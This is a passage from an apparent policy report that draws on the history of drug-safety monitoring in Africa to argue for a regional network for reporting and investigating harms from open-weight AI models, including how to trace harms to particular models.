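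Individual countries differ widely from the average. By August 2022, Nigeria had supplied 11.5 per cent of the region's reports and Eritrea 7.9 per cent. Eritrea has about 3.5 million people and Nigeria about 220 million, so Eritrea had sent roughly forty times as many reports per person. Money is unlikely to explain the difference, because Eritrea is one of the poorest countries in the world. Anything that Uppsala provides is also an unlikely explanation, because both countries had access to the same network.

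### Good reports that arrive late

Zimbabwe has one of the older schemes in Africa. Masuka and Khoza (2020), in *An analysis of the trends, characteristics, scope, and performance*, examined every report it sent to VigiBase between 1993 and 2017. Nurses wrote 68 per cent of the 4,071 reports. The median completeness score was 0.90 out of 1, which shows that reports from a poor country can be well documented.

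The trouble was that most of the reports came in the later years and from programmes limited to certain products. Targeted reporting, in which mentors encourage staff at busy clinics to report reactions to selected medicines, produced 71.5 per cent of the reports, although it began only in 2012. Vaccine monitoring produced another 16.7 per cent. Unprompted reports, which could reveal a problem with any medicine, came to 483 in 25 years, or about 19 a year. Patients sent five reports in that time.

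HIV drugs appeared in 63 per cent of the reports, because donors paid for monitoring in HIV and tuberculosis clinics. Diabetes and high blood pressure have become more common in Zimbabwe, but medicines for them barely appear in the reports. An AI network would probably develop the same bias. Philanthropy pays for most of PROMPTS, so a funder could easily require such services to report. The resulting database would contain many reports about pregnancy and almost none about crop advice or welfare decisions.

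Half of Zimbabwe's reports took more than 548 days to get from the patient's reaction to VigiBase, and a quarter took more than three years. Masuka and Khoza, drawing on their own experience of the scheme, attribute some of the irregularity to whether the national centre had enough staff to enter the data. Delays this long can cancel the benefit of pooling reports. In the example of the 15 countries, the third report is made after 24 days, but if every report takes 548 days to arrive, the central analysts won't see the third one for about 19 months. A national regulator reading the reports sent directly to it would have had three within a year.

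Reports to an AI network would need to arrive much sooner. PROMPTS seems to have changed its underlying model at least twice, so a report that took 18 months to arrive could easily be about a model the service had stopped using.

Between 2008 and 2010, health workers in Zimbabwe actively followed patients on new malaria treatments. The results were some of the country's best evidence, but they never reached VigiBase because the workers entered them in CemFlow, a different Uppsala program that did not send data to it.

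### Four years of help in Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire and Congo

If the weakness lies in local collection, an outside organisation might pay to strengthen it. The drug company GSK and the health non-profit PATH tried this in three countries from 2016. Stegmann, Jusot and colleagues (2022) describe the results in *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance*. Many of them worked for GSK or PATH, but they are frank about what went wrong.

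| Country | Before the project | During the project | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 22 reports in 17 years; no national centre | 228 reports in 18 months, 511 in 30 months | Late hiring and slow post |
| Côte d'Ivoire | National centre, but few reports | 1,247 people trained; about 80% of reports came from their facilities | Review committee never met |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | National centre, but few reports | 102 people trained and 42 reports in 7 months | COVID-19 ended the project |

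Malawi's impressive increase allowed the country to become a full member of the WHO programme in 2019, but it still amounts to only about 11 reports per million people a year, against the usual target of 200. The project had no comparison group, although it is hard to see what else could have raised reporting so sharply in a country that had never sent more than ten reports in a year.

Côte d'Ivoire and Congo had belonged to the WHO programme since 2010, but few of their health workers knew much about reporting when the project began. Membership had given the two countries access to software and worldwide data and had not changed what staff did on the wards.

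Most of the obstacles were mundane. Only 2 of Malawi's first 228 reports reached the national centre within 48 hours, and the average report took one to two months. Reports that clinic staff posted in the prepaid envelopes provided never arrived. Health workers found the three-page form too long, so Malawi replaced it with a single page, and sending reports by WhatsApp avoided some of the problems with post and e-mail. Malawi hired its national coordinator six months into the project and a data manager after 20 months. In Congo, almost two years passed between the planning meeting and the first activity, largely because of the legal agreement with the ministry.

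In Côte d'Ivoire, training produced reports of suspected harm from medicines, but the expert committee with the authority to judge whether the medicines were the cause did not meet once in 18 months, for lack of funding and coordination. An international network for reporting AI harms could miss the same failure if it measured its success by the number of reports.

### What reports from rich countries leave out

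A country that sends few reports can still benefit from other countries' reports if people there use the same products in the same way. This condition did not hold for malaria medicines. Kuemmerle and colleagues examined 40 years of VigiBase reports on these medicines, 21,312 in all. Low-income countries with malaria sent 1.2 per cent of them, and rich or malaria-free countries sent 85 per cent. The drug that appeared most often was mefloquine, which travellers take to avoid catching malaria. The reports therefore mostly described healthy travellers, while most of the people taking malaria drugs in Africa were sick, and many were small children.

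The gap was widest for the combination treatments that the WHO had recommended since 2001. National programmes handed out an estimated 240 million courses between 2004 and 2008. VigiBase held 60 reports about them, one for every 4 million courses, and 51 of the 60 came from four African countries. More reports from Europe would have added little, because hardly anyone there took these drugs. The study ends in 2008, but the reason for the gap has not changed.

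Biology and local practice add to the problem. *The Burden of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa* looked at 54 medicines whose effects vary with a patient's genes. Of the 4.6 million reports on these medicines, 1 per cent came from Africa, so a reaction that mainly affects people with a gene variant common in Zimbabwe, for example, could go undetected.

Misuse is even less visible. Sabblah and colleagues counted reports of medication errors, such as a wrong dose or the wrong product, which are drug monitoring's closest equivalent to bad advice from a chatbot. Only 15 African members sent any to VigiBase between 1997 and 2018, and 99 per cent of the reports came from Egypt, Morocco and South Africa. Kenya sent six and Nigeria two. Patients sent two-thirds of Egypt's reports, but in 13 of the 20 countries where the researchers interviewed officials, patients did not report errors directly. Some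 officials believed that patients would wrongly accuse health workers.

Open-weight models vary by place more than medicines do, because local organisations alter them and people question them in local languages. A worldwide count can therefore hide a local fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3 per cent of all reports in a shared AI database concern wrong dosage advice. The database holds 2,000 reports on one model, and 60 of them, also 3 per cent, concern dosage, so the analysts see nothing unusual. But if 100 of those 2,000 reports come from Swahili speakers, about 3 would be expected to concern dosage. If 12 do, the lower bound described earlier is about 0.86, which is above zero, so the Swahili reports contain a signal that disappears in the worldwide total. The network would find it only if people sent in those 100 reports and it recorded their language and ran the test for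 each language separately.

### The evidence from transport accidents

Some people doubt that learning from incidents works in poor countries. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) write in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, "but only in high-income countries". If this were true, it would be a strong reason not to build an AI network around shared investigations.

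The study they cite is weaker support than the sentence suggests. *The National Transportation Safety Board* (Fielding, Lo and Yang, 2010) examines a single American agency, and its summary does not compare rich and poor countries. It credits the agency's recommendations with a remarkable fall in transport deaths since 1967, which is evidence of success in one rich country but does not show what happens elsewhere.

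Other evidence on air safety is mixed. Barnett (2013), in *Moving Up*, found that between 2008 and 2012 air safety improved in the developing countries that were advancing fastest but not in the least developed ones. *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021* covers a much longer period and reports improvement in both low-income and high-income regions, although accidents remain more common in low-income regions. Neither study separates the effect of investigations from that of better aircraft, navigation and pilot training, which also saved lives.

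Poor countries probably gained from foreign investigations partly because their airlines fly the same aircraft as everyone else. If investigators find a faulty part, the manufacturer can replace it across the world's fleet, but an AI developer can't replace every copy of an open-weight model. Fielding and colleagues also say that the American agency's success depended on regulators and industry adopting its recommendations. The agency has about 400 staff, borrows many of its experts from other organisations and has no power to regulate. An international AI team set up the same way could still achieve nothing in a country where nobody adopts its recommendations.

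### The American withdrawal

The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and left the WHO on 22 January 2026. The WHO has also cut its budget. Nobody has yet published measurements of how these changes have affected drug monitoring, but the structure of the network suggests where damage is likely.

VigiBase looks fairly safe because Uppsala does not depend on American funding, but its contents are more at risk. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase shares about 11.1 million reports with the main American drug database and another 1.3 million with the American vaccine database, together almost a third of its contents. Some of these reports describe patients outside the United States. The study's data end on 31 December 2025, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, so they cannot show whether American reports have kept arriving. Both American databases are public,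 so other countries could still consult much of the information if the transfers ended.

Poor countries' own reporting is probably at greater risk. Masuka listed the ten funders that African research papers on drug safety named most often before 2020. American government agencies, including USAID, accounted for 44 of the 90 mentions. These grants funded research, not the running of national centres, but Zimbabwe's record shows that routine reporting can also follow donors' money closely. If an HIV programme closes its mentoring scheme, reports from its clinics are likely to dwindle within a year or two, because the effects of training fade quickly.

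The programme has continued since the American cuts began, with the courses in Uganda and Eritrea and a members' meeting in Cairo in October 2025. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a resolution calling for countries to strengthen safety monitoring of medicines, vaccines and "other health technologies". A ministry could reasonably argue that this phrase covers a clinic's chatbot, but the resolution provides no funding.

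### Who could do this for AI

No organisation currently does for AI what the WHO and Uppsala do for medicines. Several have some of the necessary parts.

| Body | What it already does | Who belongs | Who pays | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Monitors incidents in the news; publishes a common reporting format | 38 mostly rich countries, none in Africa | Member governments | Reports from clinics and users |
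| AI Incident Database | Accepts reports from anyone | No member states | Grants and donations | National contacts and official standing |
| International network of AI institutes | Compares methods of testing advanced models | Ten founding members; Kenya is the only one in Africa | Each member pays for itself | A public reporting channel |
| United Nations | Runs a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI | 193 countries | Members' dues and donations | Staff who investigate incidents |
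| African Union | Has a continental AI strategy | 55 African countries | Members and foreign partners | A technical team and powers over deployers |
| WHO drug programme | Collects and analyses reports of harm from medicines | More than 170 members | Uppsala's own income, governments and donors | Expertise in AI; any role outside health |

The OECD is well placed to maintain a common reporting format, since it has already written one. But it would be an awkward host for a network meant to serve Kenya and Malawi, which have no vote in it. Anyone can contribute to the AI Incident Database, but it relies heavily on a small group of volunteers, and a health ministry has no obligation to answer its e-mails. Stein and colleagues find that civil society monitoring in general is useful but has limited capacity and poor access to companies' information.

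The institutes have the technical skill to check whether a model has a suspected fault, and Kenya's membership gives at least one African government a way to request a check. They focus mostly on the most advanced models, though, and may have little interest in a small Swahili model that gives bad advice about breastfeeding. The UN has the widest membership and so the best claim to speak for countries with no AI industry. But the General Assembly created its panel of 40 experts in 2025 to assess scientific evidence, not to respond to a nurse's report within a week.

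An African body would have staff who know the local languages and could press its members to take part, but continental institutions take years to set up. African governments adopted the treaty for the African Medicines Agency in 2019, it came into force in 2021, and the agency appointed its first director-general only in 2025. An AI equivalent with all 55 members would probably not be ready until the 2030s.

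The most practical first step seems to be for a few willing countries to set up a regional centre at an existing university or regulator. It could use a short version of the OECD's format, send public summaries to the AI Incident Database and ask the institutes for help with difficult tests. Health reports could come through the national drug-safety centres. If the centre worked, the African Union could adopt it later.

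### A minimal network

Suppose 15 countries join. Each names two contacts, perhaps one in the drug-safety centre and one in the cyber incident team. Each ministry also keeps a list of the organisations that offer AI services to the public, with the model and version each one uses. The regional centre has eight staff, including clinicians and engineers, and keeps copies of the open-weight models that appear most often on those lists.

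A nurse in Lilongwe reports that a chatbot gave the wrong dose for a child. The report goes to both Malawi's contact and the regional centre at once, so nobody has to forward it. Malawi's contact gets the stored exchange from the deployer. The centre's staff find similar reports from Zambia and Tanzania, test their own copy of the model with several hundred versions of the question, and ask two clinicians to judge the answers. If the fault is real, the staff alert all 15 countries, the developer and the website that hosts the model, ideally within a week of the third report.

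Each ministry would agree in advance to pass such alerts to the deployers on its list within two days unless its own staff objected. A ministry with no time to consider an alert would therefore still pass it on, whereas in Côte d'Ivoire nothing could be done until a committee met. Because each ministry could still refuse, the arrangement would not need a treaty.

A network with eight staff and contacts in 15 countries would cost about $800,000 a year, or $53,000 per country, which is modest for an international organisation. This assumes $50,000 for each staff member, $12,000 per country for part-time contacts, $100,000 for computing, and $120,000 for translation and travel. These figures are guesses, but even double the amount would be less than most countries would spend on building the same capacity alone.

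The centre could also ask cloud companies how much people in each country use each model, as Stein and colleagues recommend governments do. These figures would let it roughly compare rates of harm, but they would not cover models that run on a clinic's own computer or a phone.

The history of drug monitoring suggests where such a network would break.

| Likely failure | What happened with medicines | Possible safeguard |
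|---|---|---|
| A contact leaves or has no time | Malawi replaced its coordinator after a year | Two contacts per country, paid by the centre |
| Reports arrive too late to matter | Half of Zimbabwe's took more than 18 months | Reports reach the country and the centre together |
| Reports cover only what donors fund | HIV drugs appeared in 63% of Zimbabwe's | A fixed budget for checking other services |
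| A few countries send nearly everything | Three countries sent 99% of Africa's error reports | Separate analysis for each country and language |
| The largest funder leaves | The United States left the WHO | No funder pays more than a quarter |

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre avoids depending on donors by selling its drug dictionary, but a regional centre for AI harms would find this hard to copy. Drug companies buy the dictionary because regulators expect coded reports, whatever Uppsala concludes about their products. A regional centre could sell AI developers tests in African languages, but its income would then come from the companies whose models it investigates, and a company that disliked its findings could buy tests elsewhere. Fees from member governments would be a safer source of income, but governments might not pay them.

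Governments could also withhold complaints about their own services. Nigeria's ministry helped to build GovGuide, so an official who receives a complaint about it may prefer not to pass it on. Sending every report straight to the regional centre would make complaints harder to withhold, and the centre could publish how many it received about each service, including the government's own. But a ministry embarrassed by these figures could leave the network, and the centre would then probably stop receiving reports from that country's citizens.

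## Whether a harm can be traced to a particular open-weight model

In the example of the nurse in Lilongwe, the regional centre could test its own copy of the model because the ministry kept a list of which model each chatbot used. Without such a list, a report usually identifies only the service, not the model it uses.

People disagree about how much it matters whether a harm can be traced to a particular model. Anyone looking for patterns in a shared database needs to know which reports concern the same model, and a legal duty on developers achieves little unless someone can show whose model caused the harm. Sceptics of monitoring doubt that investigators will often be able to establish either, and supporters of general defences, such as a delay on large money transfers, don't think investigators need to.

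For each report, drug regulators judge separately whether a medicine caused the harm and exactly which product the patient took. Both judgements are harder for AI, though open weights make part of the work easier.

### How drug regulators judge a single case

An assessor at a national centre considers whether the reaction began at a plausible time after the patient took the medicine, and whether the patient's illness or another medicine could explain it. The assessor also checks whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped the medicine and returned when they restarted it. Evidence from restarting is scarce because doctors seldom restart a medicine that seems to have hurt someone.

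The WHO programme uses six categories to express the result. Another common method, the Naranjo scale, scores the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more means the medicine definitely caused the reaction, and 5 to 8 means it probably did.

A reporting centre could adapt the WHO categories to chatbots. The right-hand column below does this for a case in which a child falls ill after a parent asks a chatbot about paracetamol.

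| Category | Evidence about a medicine | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it eased on stopping (and returned on restarting, if anyone tried) | The stored reply gives the wrong dose, the parent followed it, nothing else explains the illness, and the model repeats the mistake |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the reaction eased on stopping | The same, but nobody has rerun the model |
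| Possible | Timing fits, but an illness or another medicine could explain it | The parent also took advice from a neighbour |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible | The child fell ill before the reply arrived |
| Conditional | The assessor is waiting for more information | The deployer is still looking for the message |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | The deployer has deleted the message |

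Tracing a harm to one product can be difficult even for medicines. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* (Duga, Salvo and colleagues, 2023) examined reports in VigiBase. Patients with this disease take at least four or five medicines at once, so more than one of them could nearly always have caused a reaction. Half of the reactions began more than 61 days after treatment started, and for one kind of nerve damage in the eye the median was 302 days. The search found 349,831 cases, but Duga and colleagues could use only 7,474. They excluded the others for reasons including unspecified medicines, missing dates and patients who were being treated for something else. The last reason probably accounts for many of the exclusions, since some of these medicines are widely used antibiotics.

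A chatbot case has better evidence on timing than a medicine case, because a stored message shows to the second when the reply arrived. An investigator learns much less from stopping the chatbot than from stopping a medicine, because the parent has already given the overdose. Restarting is far more useful than with a medicine, because the investigator can send the same question to the model hundreds of times without putting any child at risk.

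This repetition can show that the model produces the wrong answer, but not that the answer caused the illness. Paeth and colleagues, who work on the AI Incident Database, point out that causation depends on what would have happened without the AI, which may be impossible to find out. The chatbot is to blame if the parent would otherwise have read the correct dose on the packet, but it made no difference if she would have asked a neighbour who gives the same wrong dose. Only an interview can help establish what she would have done.

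### What identifies a medicine, and what a chatbot lacks

A drug report can identify the product by brand name and batch number. Uppsala's dictionary links brand names to active ingredients, so analysts can pool reports on dozens of brands of the same painkiller. They can use the batch number to find a fault that affects only one production run. Staff also look for duplicates by comparing dates, ages, sexes, medicines and reactions, because a doctor and a manufacturer may both report the same patient.

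An AI service's app or phone number is like a drug's brand name, its base model like the active ingredient, and its exact file of weights like the batch. A person reporting a harm usually knows only the app or phone number. The app may not display the name of its model, and the deployer can change models without telling anyone.

Tracing a harm to a model requires more than the model's name. People often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it fits on a phone or a cheap computer, and the compressed copy can give different answers under the same name. The deployer also adds standing instructions, such as "answer briefly in Swahili", and chooses settings that control how much the wording varies. Many services also give the model documents to consult. A change in any of these can create or remove a fault.

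Paeth and colleagues note that even a developer or deployer may not know the full configuration behind an incident, because users can customise a system and records may have been lost or destroyed. They therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reports.

### How often incident records name the model

Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI Incident Database entries that name an unknown system. The whole database is free to download, but counting is awkward because its editors use several labels, such as "Unknown large language models", "Unknown voice cloning technology" and "Unknown deepfake technology", and one incident can carry more than one. The database's *Unknown generative AI systems* page covers at least 16 incidents, including fake images of an Indian plane crash and a theft of data on 7.3 million customers of a Japanese company. That is about 1 per cent of the 1,460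 incidents in the database earlier in 2026, but the true share must be higher because the page covers only one of the labels.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database with two others, including the OECD's monitor, and found 9,001 separate incidents. Of the 3,828 that involved malicious use, 1,706 (45 per cent) had no organisation recorded as the system's provider or deployer. Some of these blanks are correct, because a fraudster who runs a model at home is not an organisation, but those are also the cases where a downloaded model is hardest to trace.

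When the records do name a company, it is usually not the developer of an underlying model. Allmendinger and colleagues linked 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and had provided or deployed the system involved. Including companies that had supplied a component, such as the base model, added only 53 incidents, 11 of them through Alphabet and 10 through Meta. The number is lower because the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. But many products are built on Llama and Gemma, so 53 still seems very low unless most incident records don't mention the base model.

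### Why the model's family matters

A fault in a base model can pass to everything people build on it. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications rely on a few open models, flaws in those models can cause many related failures at once. These failures look unrelated if each application has its own name.

The earlier invented example shows how splitting reports among differently named derivatives can hide a signal. A pool of 10,000 reports contains 200 about model M, 300 about wrong dosage advice, and 24 about both. Suppose M is a family of eight derivatives, each with its own name and 25 reports, 3 of them about wrong dosage advice. The expected number for each derivative is 25 × 300 / 10,000 = 0.75. Using the same formulas as before, the information component is log₂(3.5 / 1.25) = 1.49, and its lower bound is 1.49 − 1.76 − 0.31 = −0.58. A centre that looks for a lower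 bound above zero would flag none of the eight.

If staff know that all eight share a base model, they can add the reports together. The same reports then give a lower bound of +1.23 for the family, which is a clear signal.

| What the analyst counts | Reports | About wrong doses | Expected | Information component | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight derivatives | 25 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.49 | −0.58 |
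| The whole family | 200 | 24 | 6 | 1.91 | +1.23 |
| The family, if staff know the base model for only a quarter of the reports | 50 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.70 | +0.29 |
| One faulty derivative in a sound family | 25 | 8 | 0.75 | 2.77 | +1.55 |
| The whole of that family | 200 | 8 | 6 | 0.39 | −0.83 |

The simpler rule described earlier would have flagged each of the eight derivatives, because each has the minimum of three reports, a ratio of about 4 and a chi-square value of about 7. But that rule produces many false alarms when the numbers are this small. If the 10,000 reports were spread evenly over 400 equally good models, the rule would flag about 15 of them by chance for this one type of harm. It would also fail to flag any of the eight derivatives that had one fewer report.

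The third row of the table shows that the signal is still detectable when staff can name the base model for only a quarter of the family's reports, provided that names are not missing more often for some types of harm than for others. A centre with poor records can therefore start pooling reports well before those records are complete.

Pooling can also hide a fault. In the last two rows, one derivative has 8 reports of wrong doses and the other seven have none. The fault stands out when analysts look at that derivative alone, but not when they look only at the family. HelpMum's vaccination model, which became worse during fine-tuning, could produce this pattern. Analysts should run the test on each derivative as well as on the family, though the extra tests will produce some more false alarms.

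Sidhu and colleagues raise the related, unsettled question of whether harm from one model across many separate deployments counts as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database groups a known incident with its "variants", which have the same causes, involve the same AI system and cause similar harm. This keeps the list short, but an analyst needs to know the number of variants. A centre could give the shared fault one ID number and still count every report under it.

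### Naming the model in apps, contracts and reports

The deployer normally knows which model it uses, or can ask its supplier, so disclosure is probably the easiest remedy. A health ministry could require every service it pays for to publish the base model, the version and the date of each change, which would have prevented the confusion over PROMPTS. Without the dates, staff who look up the model in June may assign a complaint from March to a model that the service adopted in April.

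Some licences already require disclosure. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who offers a product built on the model to display "Built with Llama", which identifies the model family but not the version. If a deployer objects that naming the exact version would help competitors or attackers, it could give the details to the ministry in confidence.

Report forms should also have a place to name the model. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template has fields for a product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software versions. These details could identify an app precisely without revealing the model inside it. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that includes the model's name and version. Centre staff would have to fill in these fields.

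Staff will sometimes have to guess which base model was involved in an incident. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme in which analysts mark each technical detail of an incident as "known" or "potential". A centre could mark the base model in the same way and calculate its statistics with and without the cases marked "potential".

A deployer can identify the exact file by recording its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code, so two clinics can confirm in seconds that they run identical copies. The centre also needs the name of the base model, because a derivative's checksum is no more similar to the base model's than an unrelated model's would be.

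Model hubs can show which models a model was derived from. Hugging Face shows a family tree for many models, based on what uploaders declare. A complaint about SALAMA LLM, for example, could also count towards UlizaLlama, the model its makers tuned, and Llama 2, from which UlizaLlama was derived. Some models have several parents because their makers merged the weights of different models. Casper and colleagues note that most methods for inferring ancestry from weights assume one parent. If an uploader declares two, the centre could count the report under both.

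### How well fingerprints and watermarks last

Technical methods such as watermarks and fingerprints might identify a model when nobody names it or when somebody names the wrong one. A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer puts into a model or its output. A fingerprint is a signal that links an altered copy of a model to the original. Tse and colleagues say that both are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in models that a developer hosts.

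Current watermarks for showing which model produced a piece of content do not last well. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks could become undetectable after the model was fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another. These are ordinary steps in adapting a model to Swahili or fitting it on a phone, so the watermark may disappear even if nobody is trying to remove it. Some methods hold up considerably better, but researchers have no standard test of how watermarks hold up when people make several changes in a row, as they commonly do.

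Developers report little work on tracing the origin of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. None of the reports mentioned any method for tracing a model's origin, though developers may use methods that they don't report.

Comparing the weights of two models looks more useful for a small regulator. Mapping a whole hub this way is impractical, but Casper and colleagues say that checking whether two models are related takes little computing. If a deployer says that its model comes from Gemma, a university could obtain the weights of both models and check. It should compare the deployer's model with only a short list of likely parents, because every such test makes some mistakes and a longer list would produce more false matches. A test that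 wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated models would produce about ten false matches in a search of 1,000. Researchers have also begun to test for shared ancestry using only a model's answers, which would help when a deployer won't hand over the weights.

These methods work best when the deployer cooperates, but a cooperative deployer can usually just name the model. They are least effective against criminals, who have a reason to disguise the model. They are probably most useful to a health ministry for checking the claims of suppliers who are careless or mistaken about what they sell.

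### The advantage of having the exact weights

Once investigators know which open-weight model was involved, they can run the same weights again, even years later. They usually cannot do this with a closed service, which may have changed by then. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025.

To trace a harm to a particular model well, investigators need more than the weights. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends reporting the exact versions of the model and the system around it, because investigators may have to recreate both. For a clinic's chatbot, this means keeping the standing instructions, the settings, any documents the model consulted and the earlier messages in the conversation. All of this except the weights would usually fit in a small text file.

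A model that answers a question correctly once may still have given a harmful answer earlier, because most services let the wording vary from one reply to the next. If a model gives the wrong dose in 2 per cent of its replies to a question, an investigator has to repeat the question about 150 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. Even with the variation turned off, the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips and software.

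Investigators can also change one part at a time to find where the fault began. Suppose a service gives the wrong dose in 60 of 200 trials. If the base model fails in only 4 trials, and the tuned model fails in 58 even without the service's instructions, the tuning probably introduced the fault. If the base model instead fails in 55 trials, the centre should check every other service built on it. Outsiders could rarely run this comparison on a closed system, where only the developer can test the parts separately.

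This advantage depends on somebody keeping the files. The developer's original may remain on a hub, but the tuned version may exist only on the deployer's computer, and the deployer may delete it after an upgrade. A ministry could require deployers to keep each version for two years after they stop using it. A small model takes up a few gigabytes, so storage would cost very little.

Rerunning is much less helpful when nobody knows which model to test. If a harmful message could have come from any of five equally popular models, each has a 20 per cent chance of being responsible before testing. If one model then writes such a message in 30 per cent of trials and each of the others does so in 20 per cent, the probability that the first was responsible rises to only 27 per cent. Investigators will therefore seldom be able to show that a particular model wrote a fraudster's text, even when they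 can show that it could have.

### When the deployer or the type of use is enough

South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy because the draft cited academic articles that did not exist. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1467* lists the systems involved only as "Large language models and Generative AI systems". The government still had enough information to withdraw the draft and suspend officials. It knew which department had published the document, and the sensible precaution is to check every reference, whichever model was used.

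Many cases are like this. How far investigators need to trace a harm depends on what somebody has to decide.

| Decision | What investigators need to identify |
|---|---|
| Whether one service should stop answering a type of question | The deployer |
| Whether banks should change their fraud checks | The type of use |
| Whether other services may have the same fault | The base model and version |
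| Whether the developer or the deployer introduced the fault | The exact weights, instructions and settings |
| Whether a victim deserves compensation, and from whom | All of the above, and what the victim did with the answer |

The sceptics are therefore largely right about anonymous misuse, where investigators will often fail to identify the model and can often manage without knowing it. Their argument is much weaker for AI services in clinics, farm advice and government, because a known deployer can name the model. In these cases, the base model is worth recording before anyone complains, because staff cannot tell from one report whether other services built on it share the fault.

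The register takes little work to maintain. If a country has 300 public services that use AI and each spends ten minutes updating its entry every three months, the total is about 200 hours a year, spread across 300 organisations. The centre can then rerun models, which is slower, only for the few families that produce a signal.

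## Whether detection leads to action when a model cannot be recalled

Suppose the regional centre reruns a model, confirms that it gives the wrong dose of paracetamol, and traces the fault to the base model. Sceptics of monitoring expect this finding to lead to little action, because nobody can recall the weights. Drug regulators can order a medicine off the market, so the history of withdrawn medicines shows how detection leads to action when a recall is possible.

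### What it took to withdraw 462 medicines

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched WHO records, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals for medicines that regulators or companies had withdrawn. They found 644 and excluded 182, mostly herbal or over-the-counter products and medicines that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. Almost all of the remaining 462 were first withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For each, the researchers recorded the strongest evidence available before the first country acted.

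That evidence was usually weak. For 330 of the medicines, or 71 per cent (the paper's abstract says 72), it was anecdotal, mainly doctors' reports about individual patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 withdrawals. So regulators have often acted on the kind of evidence that a reporting channel for AI could produce.

However, the review covers only withdrawn medicines, so it can't show how often regulators received similar reports and did nothing. Regulators may also have come to demand stronger evidence. Anecdotal reports were the best evidence for withdrawing 85 per cent of the withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s, but only 9 of the 26 (35 per cent) launched between 2000 and 2008. A higher standard would be easier to meet for an open-weight model, since investigators can repeat a question several hundred times in a day.

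The median time from the first published report of an adverse reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and a quarter of the medicines took 15 years or more. These figures probably exaggerate how slow regulators were, because the delay is measured from a report whose importance may have become clear only later. The median was three years for medicines launched after 1960, but that may partly reflect the shorter time available to observe them, since a medicine launched in 2000 could not have shown a 20-year delay by 2013.

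The sceptics' best evidence is that faster detection of harm from medicines did not reliably lead to faster action. Reports of harm appeared sooner after launch for newer medicines, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall after 1960 in the time from report to withdrawal. Even a three-year delay between report and action would be too long for a service like PROMPTS, which seems to have changed its underlying model at least twice.

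Other countries also often don't follow when one country withdraws a medicine. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Apart from the 43, European countries withdrew 309 medicines and African countries 63. Some of this gap may be harmless, because a country can't withdraw a medicine it never approved, and the researchers did not know where each medicine had been on sale. The search may also have missed some withdrawals, because more than half of African countries had no drug regulator website in 2009.

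### Withdrawn medicines on official lists

A later study, *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2019), avoids part of this problem by looking at medicines that governments had officially endorsed. It compared the national essential medicines lists of 137 countries with the earlier record of withdrawals. These lists name the medicines a country considers most important, and governments often use them to decide what to buy. All but one of the lists included at least one medicine that another country had withdrawn or refused to approve because of harm or lack of benefit. Those 136 lists had a median of five such medicines and a maximum of 44.

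Many of these entries may be reasonable. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, but Charles and colleagues think the 105 countries that list it may be right to do so. The 11 listed medicines that had left the market worldwide are harder to defend. One was thioridazine, a drug for psychosis that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It left the market in 2005 but appeared on 39 national lists. Governments had updated 37 of those lists after 2005, including Tanzania and Mozambique as recently as 2017.

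An entry on a list does not prove that anyone still takes the medicine, and some of the lists were old. Portugal's list included laropiprant, a medicine taken with a cholesterol treatment, but the list dated from 2011 and laropiprant stayed on the market until 2013. Even so, the thioridazine entries suggest that publishing a warning is not enough. Somebody in each country has to compare new warnings with what the government recommends or buys. A health ministry that keeps a register of AI services would likewise need to check the register whenever it hears of a faulty model.

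### The cough syrups in The Gambia

A drug regulator dealing with counterfeit tablets is in much the same position as a ministry dealing with an open-weight model, because the counterfeiter won't recall the tablets. The same can be true of a medicine from a foreign manufacturer, which may do little for a small country.

On 21 June 2022, children's syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals arrived in The Gambia. Laboratory tests later found that four of the products contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial solvents that can destroy the kidneys. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) gives the dates of the main steps.

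| Date in 2022 | What happened | Days since the syrups arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | A children's kidney doctor alerted the health ministry | 35 |
| 12 August | Hospitals and clinics had reported 37 cases and 30 deaths | 52 |
| 23 August | The ministry asked the US disease control agency for help | 63 |
| 7 September | The ministry told the public to stop using paracetamol syrups | 78 |
| 16 September | It gave the same advice about promethazine syrups, and the American team arrived | 87 |
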